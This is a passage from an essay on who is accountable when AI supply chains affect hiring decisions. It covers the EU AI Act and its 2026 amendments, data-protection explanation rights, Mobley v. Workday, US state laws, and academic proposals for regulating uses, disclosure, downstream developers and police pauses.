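The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The clerk's rejection is a small example. Suppose the model would have given her an eight, but the vendor's instruction to prefer recent experience lowered her score by one mark and the manager's instruction about payroll rules lowered it by another. She got a six, and the cut-off was seven. If either instruction had been left out, or if the cut-off had been six, the manager would have seen her CV.

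Each party in the supply chain can say that its choice would have been harmless without the others, but the rejected applicant would have got an interview if any one of them had chosen differently. Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%, so the vendor's share does not reduce the manager's.

Responsibility is harder to assign if each instruction takes two marks off her score. She then gets a four, and removing either instruction would only raise it to six, which is still a fail. The vendor can truthfully say that the manager's instruction alone would have failed her, and the manager can say the same about the vendor's. A rule that holds people responsible only when their own choice changed the outcome would wrongly excuse them both.

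Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that supply chains make AI more opaque, because each party can see only part of the chain. They call the limit of a party's view its "accountability horizon". Someone who wants to know why they were rejected therefore cannot simply ask one company.

Some of these limits on what each party can see come from contracts that the companies wrote themselves. The vendor could, for example, require its customers to report their cut-offs. The law can change some of the limits, though others result from the structure of the supply chain.

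### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies most of its duties to systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, lists among these the systems intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or make decisions about promotion and dismissal. It also lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to cut or reclaim benefits.

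For the police, the Act's high-risk list includes lie detectors and systems that judge the reliability of evidence, profile people during investigations, or assess the risk that someone will offend or become a victim. The list does not include drafting a report from body-camera audio, or summarising a social worker's notes unless the tool also helps to evaluate eligibility. Relins and Birks cite the Act as treating police uses of AI as high-risk, but many everyday uses of general-purpose models in policing seem to fall outside the list.

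These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. According to the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

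Some hiring software may be exempt from the duties for much longer. A system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that makes its first sale in November 2027 could keep selling the same software for years without complying. Replacing the model inside it should count as a significant change, but the text is unclear on this. If it does count, vendors will have a reason to keep old models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

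By contrast, the duties of general-purpose model developers are already in force, and formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). Article 53 requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". A vendor that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

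This duty reduces opacity of disclosure, but only for some people. Developers can still protect trade secrets, and those that release a model openly are mostly exempt. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must give the information to companies that integrate the model into their own systems, so an employer that pastes CVs into a chatbot has no right to it, and neither does an applicant.

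Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. If the garden-centre chain had built its own CV scorer from an ordinary chatbot, the chain would have to manage the risks, document the system and assess whether the system met the Act's requirements. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but under the 2026 amendment it would have to share documentation and known failure modes and allow access for testing.

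However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A company can therefore avoid the work by adding a sentence to its terms. Deployers that ignore the sentence, or never read it, then become responsible for a system they have no right to information about. The exception is fair to a company that keeps out of hiring, but less fair to one that bans high-risk uses while its sales staff hint at them. The European Commission's draft guidelines could limit this tactic, because they would disregard exclusions that the company's marketing contradicts.

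The rule also fits badly with casual use. When the warehouse manager asked a chatbot which worker contributed least, he may have made his employer the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether one question counts as changing a system's purpose. If it does, the employer has taken on duties that it doesn't know about and is very unlikely to fulfil.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system's output contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to describe the model's internal workings, so a deployer can't refuse on the grounds that nobody can interpret the weights. The companies in the supply chain could tell the clerk that software gave her a score of six, that the cut-off was seven and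 that the instructions favoured recent experience.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 today. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A court could decide that no hiring system is high-risk until December 2027, or that the list of high-risk systems is clear enough to apply already.

Applicants in the EU also have an older, separate right under data protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can generally ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that showing how different personal data would have changed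 the result may be.

That second ruling matters for opaque models because it allows an explanation based on varying the input. If the clerk's average score rose from six to eight when the vendor filled the gap in her CV, she would know that the gap was why she didn't get the interview, even though nobody could say how the model produced either score.

Compensation is harder to get. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They allow people to claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed job interview. The clerk would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law.

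### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a lot depends on how courts apply older laws against discrimination. The leading case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

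Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given its software their traditional job of screening applicants. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. According to Workday's filings, its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

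These rulings decided what Mobley could try to prove. They did not decide whether the software discriminated. The case is also not good evidence about general-purpose models, since it concerns Workday's screening tools as far back as 2020. It matters because of the idea that a vendor can be directly liable when its product does the employer's screening. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable on that reasoning, because the employer still does the sorting.

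The age claim also does not require Mobley to explain how the software works. He has to show that it screened out older applicants disproportionately, and Workday can then argue that the software relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Workday and its customers hold the records he needs of who applied and who got through, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle for him than the software's mathematics.

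The developer of a general-purpose model inside such a product would be harder to hold liable. Wang and colleagues point out that American law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and that courts are reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose products liable for what others do with them. A telephone company, for example, would not usually be liable for a robbery that criminals planned by phone. A component supplier is usually liable only if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the product.

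Fine-tuning makes that test difficult to apply because, once a vendor has fine-tuned a model, it may be impossible to tell which behaviour came from the developer. A faulty brake, by contrast, remains a recognisable part of a car. Wang and colleagues expect this difficulty to lead to long and expensive lawsuits. They think developers should still be held responsible because a few large companies control the models on which everyone else depends. The telephone comparison is weak because a phone company doesn't write any of the conversation.

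### State rules and federal pressure

Several states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions, and it forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the records for four years.

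Colorado went furthest with a 2024 law that would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge a refusal.

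The federal government has been pushing in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects, though people like Mobley can still bring their own. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's law by name in the order. Employers still have to follow state AI laws unless Congress or the courts override them, which an executive order can't do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

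### What each party would owe the payroll clerk

We consider the garden-centre chain first in an EU country and then in Illinois. In the middle column, we assume that the vendor's software does not qualify for the exemption for older systems.

| Party | EU, December 2026 | EU, from 2 December 2027 | Illinois, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Information for the vendor about the model's abilities and limits | The same, plus a written agreement with the vendor on information and technical access | Probably nothing specific to hiring |
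| Vendor | No high-risk duties yet | Risk management, testing, documentation and a design that people can oversee | Possible liability as the employer's agent, if a court follows the Workday ruling |
| Garden-centre chain | An explanation and human review under data protection law, if she asks | Notice that it uses the system, a trained reviewer with authority, logs for at least six months, and an explanation | Notice that it uses AI, and liability for discriminatory effects |

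The developer owes the clerk nothing in any column. It owes information to the vendor, and she benefits only if the vendor acts on it. Nobody owes her the job or an interview, because an employer may lawfully reject a good candidate for a silly reason. She has a discrimination claim only if she can connect the penalty for her employment gap with a protected characteristic, for example by showing that it excludes more women than men. Illinois also protects people with family responsibilities, which might help someone who had nursed her father.

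Her most useful right is probably human review, since it would put her CV in front of the manager. But she would only think to ask for it if she knew that software had rejected her, and for now her email doesn't include that information. The duty to tell her, which starts in December 2027, may therefore help applicants more than the grander duties alongside it.

From December 2027, public bodies, such as a council deciding on benefits, must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed and how people can complain. Most private employers are exempt.

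### Regulating uses instead of models

Wang and colleagues want governments to regulate how people use AI and the consequences. A rule for models in general has to cover uses as different as writing wedding speeches and dismissing workers, so lawmakers end up regulating technical features such as computing power, which have little to do with either use. Companies can also design around technical rules. After the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

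A rule about hiring, by contrast, applies whether an employer uses a language model, a keyword filter or a manager's judgment. It also directs attention to the details that harmed the clerk, such as the cut-off. Wang and colleagues would keep technical rules for cases where other rules are impractical, the risk is severe and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their examples include biological weapons and fake intimate images.

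Rules about use fall mainly on deployers, who often know least about the model and can do least to correct it. If a model scores carers lower wherever it is used, the developer could fix the fault once, whereas thousands of employers would each have to discover it. Wang and colleagues partly address this problem by asking regulators to examine every step that leads to a harm and identify which obstacles AI has removed. In hiring, one obstacle was the cost of building a scoring system. Now that employers can score applicants with just a prompt, a law written for a few specialist vendors may have to cover every employer that uses a chatbot.

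### Asking developers and deployers for information

Raman and colleagues argue that nobody can define a fair outcome for a model with unlimited uses, so the law should require companies to gather and share information. Developers would study how their training choices affect fairness later on, and disclose which organisations use their models and in what fields. Deployers would disclose how they use a model, whether they have modified it and which groups its users belong to. They would also test the model before and after release. Sensitive details could go to regulators or auditors rather than the public.

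This proposal addresses the limits on what each party can see. A record of which vendors use which model would let an investigator find out whether the clerk's ten rejections came from ten judgements or one. The record would also make it harder for the developer and the vendor to blame each other. Raman and colleagues are cautious about asking developers to remove bias themselves. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding the racist clauses that once kept some people from buying homes.

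Raman and colleagues acknowledge that information does not correct anything by itself. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers several months after New York City began enforcing its audit rule and found that only 18 had published an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the rule, because employers have some discretion over whether it covers their tools, but applicants learned nothing either way. A disclosure rule needs a clear scope and someone with the power to act on what is disclosed.

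### Duties for those who modify models

A vendor that fine-tunes a model can undo the original developer's precautions. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) addresses this problem. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning it or building software that extends what it can do. These companies know what the product is for, which the original developer usually does not. Requiring them to test the modified model and report incidents would place the duty on the company that made the change.

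Williams and colleagues nevertheless recommend this only as a fallback, because there are a great many of these companies, some of them tiny, and they may lack the access or information to find the risks they have created. The researchers favour voluntary guidance and rules that make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications. These companies would have direct duties only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for the dangers the paper emphasises, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the original developer can block some requests for everyone.

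The proposal suits hiring less well, because no developer can block every unwise preference for recent experience. It also leaves out organisations that use a model without modifying it, though small changes in ordinary use can matter a great deal. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's description to the prompt, the hiring decisions of unmodified models shifted by several percentage points. A duty that applied only to those who modify a model might cover the vendor but miss the manager who wrote the extra line in the prompt and chose the cut-off.

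### Pausing police use

Relins and Birks make the most demanding proposal. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks and produced results. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough, and could withdraw its approval if a model changed. They also propose that a force should choose a task-specific tool if one could do the job and the force had the data and expertise to build it. Otherwise, the force should record why it could not.

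Relins and Birks's best argument is that once a force has paid for a system, trained its officers and promised savings, it will find it hard to stop, whatever the evidence shows. Forces may also lose less by waiting than vendors suggest. Relins and Birks accept that the possible productivity gains are real, but the randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no clear time saving from AI-drafted reports, so a force that waited for better evidence on that use might not give up much.

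But trials are needed to gather the evidence, and the Manchester trial was itself an operational use. A pause would therefore need an exception for controlled trials, with the drafts kept and compared with the recordings. A pause could also push officers towards using personal accounts. Preferring task-specific tools does not guarantee fairness, as COMPAS showed.

Relins and Birks also argue that open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness, which is in tension with their description of the evidence needed to end the pause as "a concrete and achievable standard". The pause would never end if nobody could judge whether a summary is good enough. But if people can agree on the facts a summary must contain and count how often a model omits them, the case for a pause has to be made separately for each task. That case would be strong for a tool that assesses whether a witness is reliable,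 and much weaker for one that finds every mention of a car in 400 pages and links each one to its source.
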